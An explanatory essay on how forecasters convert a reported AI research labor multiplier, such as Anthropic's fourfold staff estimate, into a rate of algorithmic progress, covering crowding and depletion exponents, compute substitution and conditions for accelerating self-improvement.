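# Converting an AI research labor multiplier into a rate of algorithmic progress

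## What a labor multiplier and a rate of algorithmic progress measure

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, and some publish estimates of how much the models help. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its technical staff felt about four times as productive with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they would with no AI at all. This very likely does not mean that the company's algorithms will improve four times as fast. Anthropic itself estimated that the effect on its overall progress was less than a factor of two.

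"Algorithms" here means everything in the recipe for building a model apart from computing power, including the architecture, the training procedure, and the choice of data. Researchers who get more done will find better recipes sooner, but they still have to test ideas on a limited stock of chips, they sometimes duplicate one another's work, and they find the easiest ideas first. Economists have long studied the same problem in other fields of research, and AI forecasters have borrowed their tools. Using those tools requires being careful about what the labor multiplier and the rate of algorithmic progress each mean.

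### The labor multiplier

A labor multiplier, m, is the factor by which a team would have to multiply its labor to do as well without AI as it does with AI, with everything else unchanged. The laboratory's managers would therefore be indifferent between having the AI and having m times as much labor without it.

A labor multiplier can refer to more hours of work per employee or to more employees. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates the two in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique of the fourfold figure. Under "serial labor acceleration" of 4x, every employee does four hours of work for each hour on the clock, without tiring, in meetings as much as in coding, and with no AI. Under "parallel labor acceleration" of 4x, the company has four times as many employees, with the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company, again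 with no AI. Redwood Research considers the extra hours much more useful than the extra people. One person working at four times the speed can finish a sequence of steps in a quarter of the time, whereas four people often have to wait for each other. A multiplier of four is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which kind of acceleration it refers to.

The speedup on individual tasks also differs from the labor multiplier, and is usually larger. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish in one week what would have taken her four weeks by hand: one week for an experiment she needed, and three for interactive plots, a dashboard and some extra checks. AI made her four times as fast at the work she did. Without AI, however, she would have run the experiment and skipped the rest. If the extras were worth half a week of useful work to the laboratory, her labor multiplier is 1.5. Redwood Research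 calls the speedup on the work she did, fourfold here, "current work acceleration".

Timing the tasks she had before AI leads to the opposite error, an underestimate. If coding filled half her week and now goes ten times as fast, the same tasks take 0.55 of a week, a speed-up of 1.8x. But she can now turn to code-heavy projects she would never have started before, so the true multiplier may be somewhat above 1.8.

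The share of work that AI does, such as its share of lines of code, is the worst measure to convert into a labor multiplier. If AI writes 90% of the code, people don't necessarily get ten times as much done, because the lines that AI writes may be the easy ones, and people still spend hours learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do.

Survey questions can avoid some of this by asking about value instead of speed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work. Looking back, they estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. These are still opinions, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks this may be because they had in mind earlier findings that people misjudge their own gains from AI.

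An individual's productivity gain differs enough from a whole company's to matter in practice. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model rated themselves in informal polls at around 12 times their unaided productivity. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and gave those polls very little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR discounted them because people had answered with little effort and because individual improvement does not equal acceleration of the company.

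### Algorithmic progress and the progress multiplier

The rate of algorithmic progress has a cleaner definition than the labor multiplier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The rate of algorithmic progress is the factor by which that requirement falls each year. Suppose a model with a certain score takes 9 million chip-hours to train today. If algorithmic progress runs at 3x a year, a model with the same score will take 3 million chip-hours a year from now, and 1 million the year after. A laboratory could also keep using 9 million chip-hours and, a year from now, train a better model that would need 27 million with today's algorithms.

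The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on what one counts. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, they cite an estimate of 3x a year. For the whole process, including later stages, they cite one estimate of 3.5x a year and another of 10x. A forecaster has to pick one of these figures as the base rate, which is the rate of progress before applying a multiplier for AI help.

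The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI help speeds up algorithmic progress. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to their scenario *AI 2027*, defines the multiplier as N if a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in N weeks without. Neither version of the company may scale up its compute by much, so that the comparison measures only algorithmic progress. Both have the staff and chips that the company would have had on its earlier trend. In the version without AI, models may still be the subjects of experiments or generate training data, as they already do, but they may not write experiment code or help decide which ideas to try.

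Because the definition counts weeks, a multiplier acts on the exponent of a growth rate. With a base rate of 3x a year, a progress multiplier of 2 produces two years of progress in one, so compute requirements fall by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 over the year, rather than 3 × 2 = 6. At a multiplier of 4, the yearly factor is 81. The effect looks smaller when expressed as a halving time. At 3x a year, compute requirements halve about every seven and a half months, and a multiplier of 2 cuts that to a little under four.

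### The chain from labor to overall progress

Four quantities stand in a row:

labor multiplier → research effort → rate of algorithmic progress → rate of all AI progress

A reported labor multiplier can shrink at each step of the conversion to a rate of algorithmic progress, and it may be too large to begin with if it measures the time a company's staff save on tasks.

The models combine everything that goes into the search for better algorithms into a single quantity, research effort (R). In Cunningham and colleagues' version, R includes human researchers, AI systems that do research, and experiment compute, which is the computing power used to test ideas. They assume that a given amount of R has the same effect on algorithms whatever mix of inputs produces it. This assumption, which could be wrong, lets them use the record of human research to predict the effect of AI research. Because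 R includes experiment compute, a laboratory with four times the labor and the same chips has less than four times the research effort. AI assistants also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months, but they have no figure for the size of that share.

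Some critics go further and argue that any step AI cannot speed up sets a hard ceiling. If gathering human data takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that bottlenecks are real, and they expect a hundredfold speedup in coding to speed up research by far less than that, but they reject the critics' inference. Their counterexample is an AI that cannot help run experiments but is very good at choosing them. Even if running experiments were half of the work, progress could more than double because the team would learn more from each one. The time shares of today's tasks are therefore a poor guide to the ceiling, and the debate should be about how much better the choice of experiments can get.

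Crowding and depletion both reduce how much extra research effort speeds up algorithmic progress. Crowding occurs when researchers working at the same time get in each other's way or chase the same idea, which the models represent with the exponent λ. Depletion means that each further improvement takes more effort as algorithms get better, which they represent with the exponent β. Crowding reduces the gain immediately, while depletion builds up over months and years, so a laboratory whose labor jumps fourfold and then stays there would see its fastest progress early on. Redwood Research deliberately leaves out depletion and estimates the speed of progress at the moment of the jump. Under its rough guess about how labor and compute combine, 4x serial labor acceleration makes algorithmic progress about 2.15x as fast.

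The last arrow needs only arithmetic, provided one knows how much of AI progress came from algorithms before AI began to help. The rest comes from ever larger training runs, and AI research assistants do not by themselves make those grow any faster. Writing s for the share from algorithms and P for the progress multiplier,

overall speed-up = s × P + (1 − s).

Kokotajlo and Lifland put s at about half, so an algorithmic multiplier of 10 gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5x overall. As a shortcut, they also halve the algorithmic multiplier. This gives 5x in the same example, which is close enough, but the shortcut fails near 1, where it would turn a multiplier of 1 (no help from AI) into 0.5 (a slowdown).

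The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect point to a smaller share for algorithms. Training compute has grown 4–5x a year, and the pretraining estimate of algorithmic progress is 3x a year. Because the two factors multiply, their shares are proportional to their logarithms, which puts the share from algorithms at about two fifths (ln 3 divided by ln 13.5, taking 4.5x for compute). The same algorithmic multiplier of 10 then yields an overall multiplier of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 = 4.6x. With the estimate of 10x a year, the share from algorithms rises to about three fifths, close to the two thirds that Redwood Research prefers.

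| Algorithmic progress multiplier | Overall, algorithms two fifths | Overall, algorithms half | Overall, algorithms two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.5x | 1.7x |
| 5x | 2.6x | 3.0x | 3.7x |
| 10x | 4.6x | 5.5x | 7.0x |
| Needed for 2x overall | 3.5x | 3.0x | 2.5x |

The formula also assumes that compute keeps growing at its old pace. If a laboratory's training runs stopped growing, the second term would be zero. At a share of one half, an algorithmic multiplier of 10 would then give an overall speed-up of 5x instead of 5.5x, which is a small loss. A multiplier of 2 would give no overall speed-up instead of 1.5x.

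A harder problem is that algorithms and compute may not be separable in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved faster at the largest scale (2.5x a year) than at small scale (1.5x), meaning that some new methods help only in big training runs. They also write down an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Nobody thinks this version is literally true, but a milder form would make the overall speed-up smaller than every entry in the table.

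### Who uses the conversion

Forecasters need this conversion to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long people alone would take to get from one level of AI ability to the next, then divide by progress multipliers that rise along the way. Doubling the multipliers roughly halves the time.

AI companies need this conversion because some of their safety commitments take effect at a given speed of progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Some readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the pace of overall capability progress or doubling the productivity of researchers, and the company reworded the definition in version 3.1. On Redwood Research's constants, doubling the speed at which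 researchers work speeds up overall progress by only about 1.3x, and doubling the pace of overall progress takes a serial labor acceleration of about 5.3x.

Other conversions give different thresholds. By Redwood Research's reading, the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would require about 8x. In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the test to overall progress and estimated that reaching the threshold through productivity gains would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff had reported, or about 40x. Redwood Research finds that requirement implausible for a true labor multiplier, but allows that it might make sense if the staff survey mostly captured impressions.

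METR's investigation in autumn 2026 started with the pace at which Anthropic's models were improving, which it put at about twice the earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR took this to mean that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. He promised the company's own assessment against the policy within weeks.

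## More researchers at once and harder ideas over time

Forecasters took their equation for crowding and depletion from the economics of growth. Charles Jones, an economist now at Stanford, published the original in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. In the notation that Tadepalli (2026), a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, applies to AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it is

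dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the amount of efficiency that a laboratory adds per unit of time. R is research effort from any source, and the easiest way to picture it for now is as a number of equally able researchers. δ is a constant that converts effort into efficiency. It cancels out whenever one compares a laboratory that has AI help with the same laboratory without it. That leaves the two exponents, λ for crowding and β for depletion, whose roles are clearer after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

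growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort doubles the growth rate. If β is 0.5, once algorithms are four times as efficient, the same team improves them at half the old rate. Some papers write φ for 1 − β, and Jones (2021) says in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that he switches between the two.

### More effort at one moment

Suppose research effort jumps from R to m × R overnight. Algorithms have had no time to change, so A is the same just before and just after the jump. The only thing that differs is the term in R, and the ratio of the two speeds is

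(m × R)^λ / R^λ = m^λ

This is the immediate speed-up. β plays no part in it.

| Research effort multiplied by | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2x |
| 4 | 1.5x | 2.0x | 2.8x | 4x |
| 10 | 2.0x | 3.2x | 5.6x | 10x |
| 100 | 4.0x | 10x | 32x | 100x |

Forecasters who disagree about λ will give similar answers for a doubling of research effort, which multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by between 1.2x and 2x. For a hundredfold increase, their answers can differ by a factor of 25. The multiplier in the table applies to all research effort, not just to labor.

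The most familiar reason for λ to be below 1 is duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes". A company that doubles its workers, land and machines can at least build a second copy of its factory and make twice as many goods. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research has no such guarantee. Two teams may discover the same algorithm, and the second discovery is worth almost nothing because anyone can already use the first. Extra effort therefore helps only to the extent that people can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

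Some steps also have to wait for others. Suppose a project needs six rounds of experiments, each of which takes a week to run and depends on the results of the last. Ten times as many researchers may plan the rounds better, but they can't finish in under six weeks. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a crash programme could succeed in building human-level AI, argues that investment speeds up progress much more when a field has several approaches to try at once and gets quick feedback on each than when the problems come in a fixed order. Within a training run, too, much of the computation must wait for earlier computation. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one takes faster chips or some other technical advance.

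Coordination is the remaining difficulty. A large group has to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread itself sensibly across research directions and merge its work. AI researchers could be much better at this than people. A new copy of a model can start with everything the other copies know and read their code and experiment logs without months of onboarding. Trammell adds that AI models presumably won't leave to found a competitor, so rival companies should repeat less of each other's work. But copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. It is therefore hard to say whether λ is higher for AI researchers or for people.

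### Faster or better researchers

The exponent λ reduces the gain from effort that a laboratory adds in parallel, but faster work can avoid this reduction. If everyone in the laboratory worked four times as fast, and experiments also finished four times as fast, the laboratory would get through four ordinary years in one, so progress would be 4x as fast whatever the value of λ. With four times as many people at the ordinary speed and λ at 0.5, progress would be only 2x as fast. Doubling both speed and headcount with the same λ would give 2 × 2^0.5, or about 2.8x.

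AI speeds up thinking and coding much more than it speeds up experiments, so the full 4x is an upper limit. This is partly why Redwood Research gets only about 2.15x from a fourfold serial acceleration. Today, an AI assistant that fixes a bug in two minutes instead of an afternoon gives a serial speedup, because it shortens the chain of steps between experiments. Fifty agents that each try a variant overnight add parallel effort, so λ applies to them in full.

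Better researchers are harder to fit into the equation, because R can represent higher quality only as a larger quantity. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and most people who have worked in research would probably agree. If he is right, no number of copies of a mediocre model can replace a good one, and a modest gain in ability may be worth more than a very large gain in headcount.

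Research taste is the clearest case, because copies with the same taste will tend to pick similar experiments, so adding more of them does little to improve the choice. A model with better taste gets more out of the chips the laboratory already has. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures the taste of AI systems against that of human experts, treats better taste as a separate channel of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calibration, in which more capable AI helps only by increasing the research work done per unit of compute spent on running AI.

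A modeler can still keep the equation by converting quality into headcount in small steps. The modeler estimates how many ordinary researchers would match a slightly better team, then assumes that each further step up in ability multiplies the equivalent headcount by the same factor. If each step doubles the headcount and λ is 0.5, each step makes progress 1.4x as fast. The resulting "number of researchers" soon becomes far too large to read as a literal number of copies. It is a reasonable score for ability if gains in ability keep having the same effect beyond the human range, which no one has data on yet.

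### A ceiling on parallel work

With λ constant, every doubling of effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however much effort there already is. Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, thinks this is the weak point of the standard models. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Under the standard equation, enough engineers could do it in ten minutes or even less.

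A laboratory also cannot run every possible experiment at once, no matter how many chips it has. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

Trammell therefore adds a second quantity, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever lets people or AI systems divide work, do it in parallel and recombine it. For the factory, this could be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. For AI research, he points to Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the raw effort available and the most effort that can be put to use with existing tools.

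If a laboratory's tools can absorb at most twenty times its present effort and λ is 0.5, a fourfold increase in effort still makes progress 2x as fast. A hundredfold increase makes it only 20^0.5, or about 4.5x, as fast, instead of the 10x in the table.

Trammell has no estimate of the ceiling. He thinks that in the past these tools have usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to matter more. This suggests that his objection applies to large multipliers but not small ones. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3x a year. At that pace, a multiplier of 4 is like doing less than two years of hiring at once, which is not far outside what laboratories have managed. A multiplier of 100 is like doing more than five years of hiring at once, with no time to develop the tools and habits that normally develop as staff grows. The bottom row of the table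 is therefore much more of an extrapolation than the rows for 2 and 4.

AI researchers may well raise the ceiling. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when research passes from people to machines, because machines are much easier to coordinate. Further gains would depend on more research into coordination, which also has diminishing returns.

### Harder ideas and the fading speed-up

Economists have good evidence that β is above zero. Jones gives two examples from his work with colleagues. In the United States, productivity growth has been stable or falling for decades while the number of researchers has risen rapidly, which fits a β of about 3 if λ is 1. The density of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year for some decades, but by the end it took 18 times as much research effort to keep up that pace as it had in the early 1970s. This gives a β of only about 0.2, which means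 ideas got harder to find much more slowly for chips than for the economy as a whole.

AI research has also used up some of its easiest gains. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Each was a large improvement that a laboratory can make only once.

To see how fast depletion wears away the immediate speed-up, suppose research effort has been growing at a constant rate n and algorithmic progress has settled into steady growth. AI then multiplies effort by M, permanently, and effort keeps growing at n from its new level. Adding up the law of motion over time gives, in Tadepalli's version,

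A^β = A₀^β + βδ × (sum of R^λ over time)

where A₀ is efficiency at the moment AI arrives. For simplicity, set A₀ to 1. Without AI, A^β rises from 1 to e^(λnt) after t years, so research has added e^(λnt) − 1. With AI, every bit of research adds M^λ times as much, so A^β reaches 1 + M^λ (e^(λnt) − 1). The growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ divided by A^β. Dividing the growth rate with AI by the growth rate without it gives the progress multiplier at time t:

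S(t) = M^λ e^(λnt) / (1 + M^λ (e^(λnt) − 1))

At t = 0 this is M^λ, as before. As t grows it falls towards 1.

Suppose λ = β = 0.5, effort triples every year, and AI multiplies effort by 9. Without AI, algorithms would then also improve 3x a year.

| Time since the jump | Progress multiplier | Efficiency relative to no AI | Lead in years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.0x | 1x | 0 |
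| 6 months | 2.0x | 2.2x | 0.7 |
| 1 year | 1.6x | 3.4x | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 1.3x | 5.4x | 1.5 |
| 4 years | 1.1x | 7.7x | 1.9 |
| Eventually | 1x | 9x | 2 |

The laboratory starts at 3x its normal speed, but half of the extra speed is gone after about six months, and it makes 2.1 years' worth of normal progress over the first year. A survey in the month a model comes out will tend to measure the initial speed, so anyone comparing a company's claims with its results has to know whether a figure is the initial speed or the first-year average.

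The laboratory keeps its lead after its progress returns to the normal rate. Its algorithms end up 9 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been at the same date, which is two years of normal progress. The lead from a one-off multiplier M always equals the time that effort would have taken to grow by a factor of M without AI, whatever the values of λ and β. Here that is two years, because M is 9 and effort triples yearly. If staff were the only input and grew 2.3x a year, a fourfold multiplier would give a lead of a little over a year and a half.

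A lasting speed-up requires a multiplier that keeps growing. Suppose AI's multiplier doubles every year while other effort triples. Total effort then grows sixfold a year, and progress settles at ln 6 / ln 3, or about 1.6 times its old rate, for as long as the doubling continues. A growing multiplier is closer to the present situation than a single jump, because companies replace their models every few months. If a laboratory reports the same labor multiplier two years in a row, its extra speed will probably have faded in the second year, but it may not fade at all while the multiplier is still rising.

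### When AI supplies the research effort

So far M has come from outside. Once AI does the research itself, better algorithms also increase the effort that goes into finding the next ones. In the simplest case AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes

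growth rate of A = (a constant) × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as algorithms improve if r = λ/β is above 1, and falls if r is below 1. Forecasters call r the returns to research. It is the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, one doubling of cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, which provides more than enough AI researchers for the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.5, the same doubling of effort provides too few.

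Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. If the first takes six months, the next three take:

| λ | β | r | Length of the next three doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 5.0, 4.2, 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 8.5, 12, 17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over three years. This can't happen, so the equation must fail before then, but it implies that progress would accelerate a great deal first. The top and bottom rows have the same r and both accelerate, but the bottom row does so much faster because its λ is higher.

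Tadepalli reports central estimates of r for software research between 0.8 and 4, so the evidence does not settle whether r is above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress under the simplifying assumptions. The threshold is well above 1 if doubling algorithmic efficiency less than doubles research effort because people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues use this point to answer I. J. Good, the mathematician who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. They argue that even full automation of AI research does not guarantee one, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines improve. They also note that the exponents may change, so progress could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

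Tadepalli's own model has two conditions instead of one. AI has to get cheaper to run, so that there are more AI researchers, and it has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks. The condition that is further from being met determines the pace of progress. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over all of them, and the number of AI researchers stays the same.

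Other feedback loops make acceleration easier. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add the gains that flow between fields of research and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. The combined strength of all the loops then has to outweigh diminishing returns, so growth could become explosive even if r for software alone were somewhat below 1. In a simple simulation, automating software research fully and other sectors by only 5% makes growth explosive within six years.

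Trammell's ceiling works in the opposite direction. If r is below 1, progress in his model still does not explode. If r is above 1, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with research effort, progress explodes, as in the standard result. If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without causing indefinite acceleration. Estimates of r from past data are therefore stronger evidence about whether an explosion is impossible than about whether one will happen.

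### What past growth reveals about λ and β

Steady growth makes r easy to calculate. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, R^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant too, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

If research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year, r is 1. If efficiency has grown ninefold a year with the same growth in effort, r is 2, because growth rates here are logarithms and log 9 is twice log 3.

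The same record is almost no help in estimating λ and β separately. Jones's β of 3 for the American economy assumes that λ is 1, but the data fit a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.5 equally well, and r is one third in both cases. If researchers slowly become less productive, ideas may be getting harder to find, or the growing number of researchers may be getting in each other's way. When effort and technology both grow smoothly, the two explanations produce the same curve. β also depends on the units of A. If we measured progress by the square of algorithmic efficiency, the growth rate would double and β would halve. Tadepalli therefore measures efficiency by how much AI research a unit of compute can do, which makes r comparable with the threshold of 1.

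r determines whether self-driven progress would speed up or slow down, but it isn't enough to convert today's labor multiplier into today's rate of progress, because the immediate speed-up is M^λ, which does not include r. In every row below, r is 1, effort triples yearly and AI multiplies effort by 9.

| λ and β | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | Lasting gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
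| 0.3 | 1.9x | 1.5x | 1.3x | 9x |
| 0.5 | 3.0x | 1.6x | 1.3x | 9x |
| 0.75 | 5.2x | 1.5x | 1.2x | 9x |
| 1 | 9.0x | 1.4x | 1.1x | 9x |

The four laboratories have identical histories, but on the day AI arrives, one speeds up less than twofold and another ninefold. A year later they are almost indistinguishable, and they end up in the same place. A forecaster therefore needs a precise value of λ to tell whether a company has doubled its rate of progress this quarter, but not to predict where algorithms will be in five years.

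To measure λ, researchers need effort to change sharply while the stock of ideas stays the same. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient, with the same fixed period for each group. This would show at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size rises with better coordination software. Every group would start from the same algorithms, so the effect of λ would not be confused with that of β. However, small models train quickly, and agents who get results within minutes have much less reason to wait for one another than a team whose experiments take weeks. The test's estimate of λ would therefore probably be too high for research on the largest models.

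## Research labor and experiment compute as joint inputs

The exponent λ applies to research effort, but AI companies report multipliers on labor alone. To convert a labor multiplier into an effort multiplier, a forecaster has to know how much labor and experiment compute each contribute to research effort, and how far extra labor can make up for a fixed stock of chips.

### Why a new algorithm needs trial runs

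Improving a training recipe takes researchers' time to think of and code changes, and chips to train the models that test them. Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a change will help. For example, a researcher might have an idea for a new learning-rate schedule, the rule for how strongly a model adjusts itself at each stage of training. She writes the code, then trains one small model with the new schedule and one with the old. If the new schedule does better, she repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, because an advantage can shrink or vanish as models grow. Then she checks that it still helps alongside her colleagues' changes.

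A researcher can partly substitute labor for experiment compute, and compute for labor. When compute is scarce, she can spend another week deciding which run would teach her most. She can also save time by letting a program try hundreds of training schedules and keep the best, which wastes compute but takes little thought. A labor multiplier speeds up algorithmic progress a lot if researchers can keep replacing compute with thought, and very little if they soon run out of ways to do it.

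### The CES formula

Economists describe trades of this kind with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

R = [α E^ρ + (1 − α) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E is experiment compute, L is research labor and R is research effort, each measured as a multiple of today's level. The weight on compute is α, which lies between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 0.5, a 10% fall in the price of compute relative to wages leads a laboratory to use about 5% more compute per researcher.

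If AI multiplies labor by m and compute stays where it is, research effort rises by a factor of

[α + (1 − α) m^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ at 1, labor and compute are perfect substitutes, and the factor is the weighted average α + (1 − α)m. With α at 0.5, ten times the labor gives 5.5 times the effort. This case is implausible because it implies that a lab with no chips could still do research at half speed.

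As ρ approaches 0, m^ρ gets close to 1 + ρ ln m, and the expression approaches m^(1 − α), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. Every tenfold increase in labor then multiplies effort by the same amount, 3.2x if α is 0.5, and effort has no upper limit.

When ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements. As m grows, m^ρ shrinks towards zero, so labor's term drops out of the bracket and only α remains. Effort therefore cannot exceed α^(1/ρ) times its starting level, however much labor the laboratory adds. If α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.65, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1.54), or 2.9x.

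| ρ | σ | Research effort with 10x labor (α = 0.5) | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 5.5x | none |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | none |
| −0.155 | 0.87 | 2.9x | 88x |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 2.1x | 2.9x |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4x | 1.4x |

At a tenfold multiplier, a ρ of −0.155 gives nearly the same result as Cobb-Douglas, although only the former limits how much labor can add. At a ρ of −2, ten times the labor already delivers almost all the gain that labor can provide. The crowding exponent λ then reduces these figures further. With λ at 0.5, a 2.1x rise in research effort makes algorithmic progress about 1.5x as fast.

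Some critics argue that if AI cannot speed up a step that takes 10% of researchers' time, research as a whole can speed up at most tenfold. This argument is also a case of this formula, with ρ = −1 and a weight of 0.1 on that step. It assumes that the steps happen in sequence and that doing more of one never reduces the need for another. These critics are therefore assuming a value of ρ, usually without saying so.

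*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the sign of ρ also affects whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If ρ is above 0, the returns to research, r, must exceed 1, as before. If ρ is 0 (the Cobb-Douglas case), (1 − α) × r must exceed 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts α at about two thirds, so each estimate of r must be divided by about three, which brings all of that paper's estimates below 1. If ρ is below 0, research effort eventually levels off at its ceiling, and progress can accelerate without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

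### What a laboratory's budget reveals

Spending data give a rough value for α. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion a year on experiment compute and $1 billion on research staff, and its managers see no gain in moving money between them. An extra million dollars then adds the same research effort whichever way they spend it. Because 1% more compute costs $20 million and 1% more staff costs $10 million, the extra compute must add twice as much effort. If 1% more of both adds 1% to effort, compute contributes two thirds of a percent and staff one third, the same as their shares of the budget.

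The general derivation follows the same steps. Let w be the wage and p the price of compute. A laboratory that reaches its level of effort at the lowest cost gets the same extra effort, k, from the last dollar spent on either input, so one more unit of labor adds k × w and one more unit of compute adds k × p. The percentage gain in effort from 1% more labor is then k × wL / R, and the gain from 1% more compute is k × pE / R. Under constant returns to scale the two add up to 1, which means that k / R = 1 / (wL + pE). Labor's percentage gain is therefore

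wL / (wL + pE)

which is labor's share of research spending. In the CES formula, this is 1 − α at the starting point. Cunningham and colleagues point out that assuming constant returns costs nothing here, because the exponent on research effort can absorb any departure from it.

The rule depends on managers choosing well and being able to buy what they want. If they misjudge, budget shares still reflect what they believe each input adds. If chips are too scarce for a laboratory to buy as many as it wants at the going price, an extra chip is worth more than it costs, and compute's budget share understates α. One commenter on Davidson's work suspects that laboratories spend too little on talent out of habit, in which case compute's share would overstate α.

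A budget share does not determine ρ, however. All five rows of the table describe a laboratory that spends half its research budget on labor. If such a laboratory adds 10% more labor, its effort rises by 4.6% with ρ at −2 and by 5.0% with ρ at 1, a difference too small to detect. With ten times the labor, its effort rises to 1.4x and 5.5x its original level for the same two values. The gain from another 1% of labor also changes as labor grows. With ρ at −0.65, it falls from 0.5% to 0.18% by the time labor has grown tenfold. It stays constant only in the Cobb-Douglas case, so raising a large multiplier to the power of labor's budget share assumes that ρ is 0.

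Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to measure substitution directly. A laboratory could give teams random amounts of labor and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey is probably too imprecise to determine ρ. With α at 0.5, doubling labor raises effort by 1.41x if ρ is 0 and by 1.36x if it is −0.65, and no manager can judge progress that precisely. Asking about ten times the researchers would widen the gap between these cases, but no manager has experienced such an increase.

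### The compute-bottleneck objection

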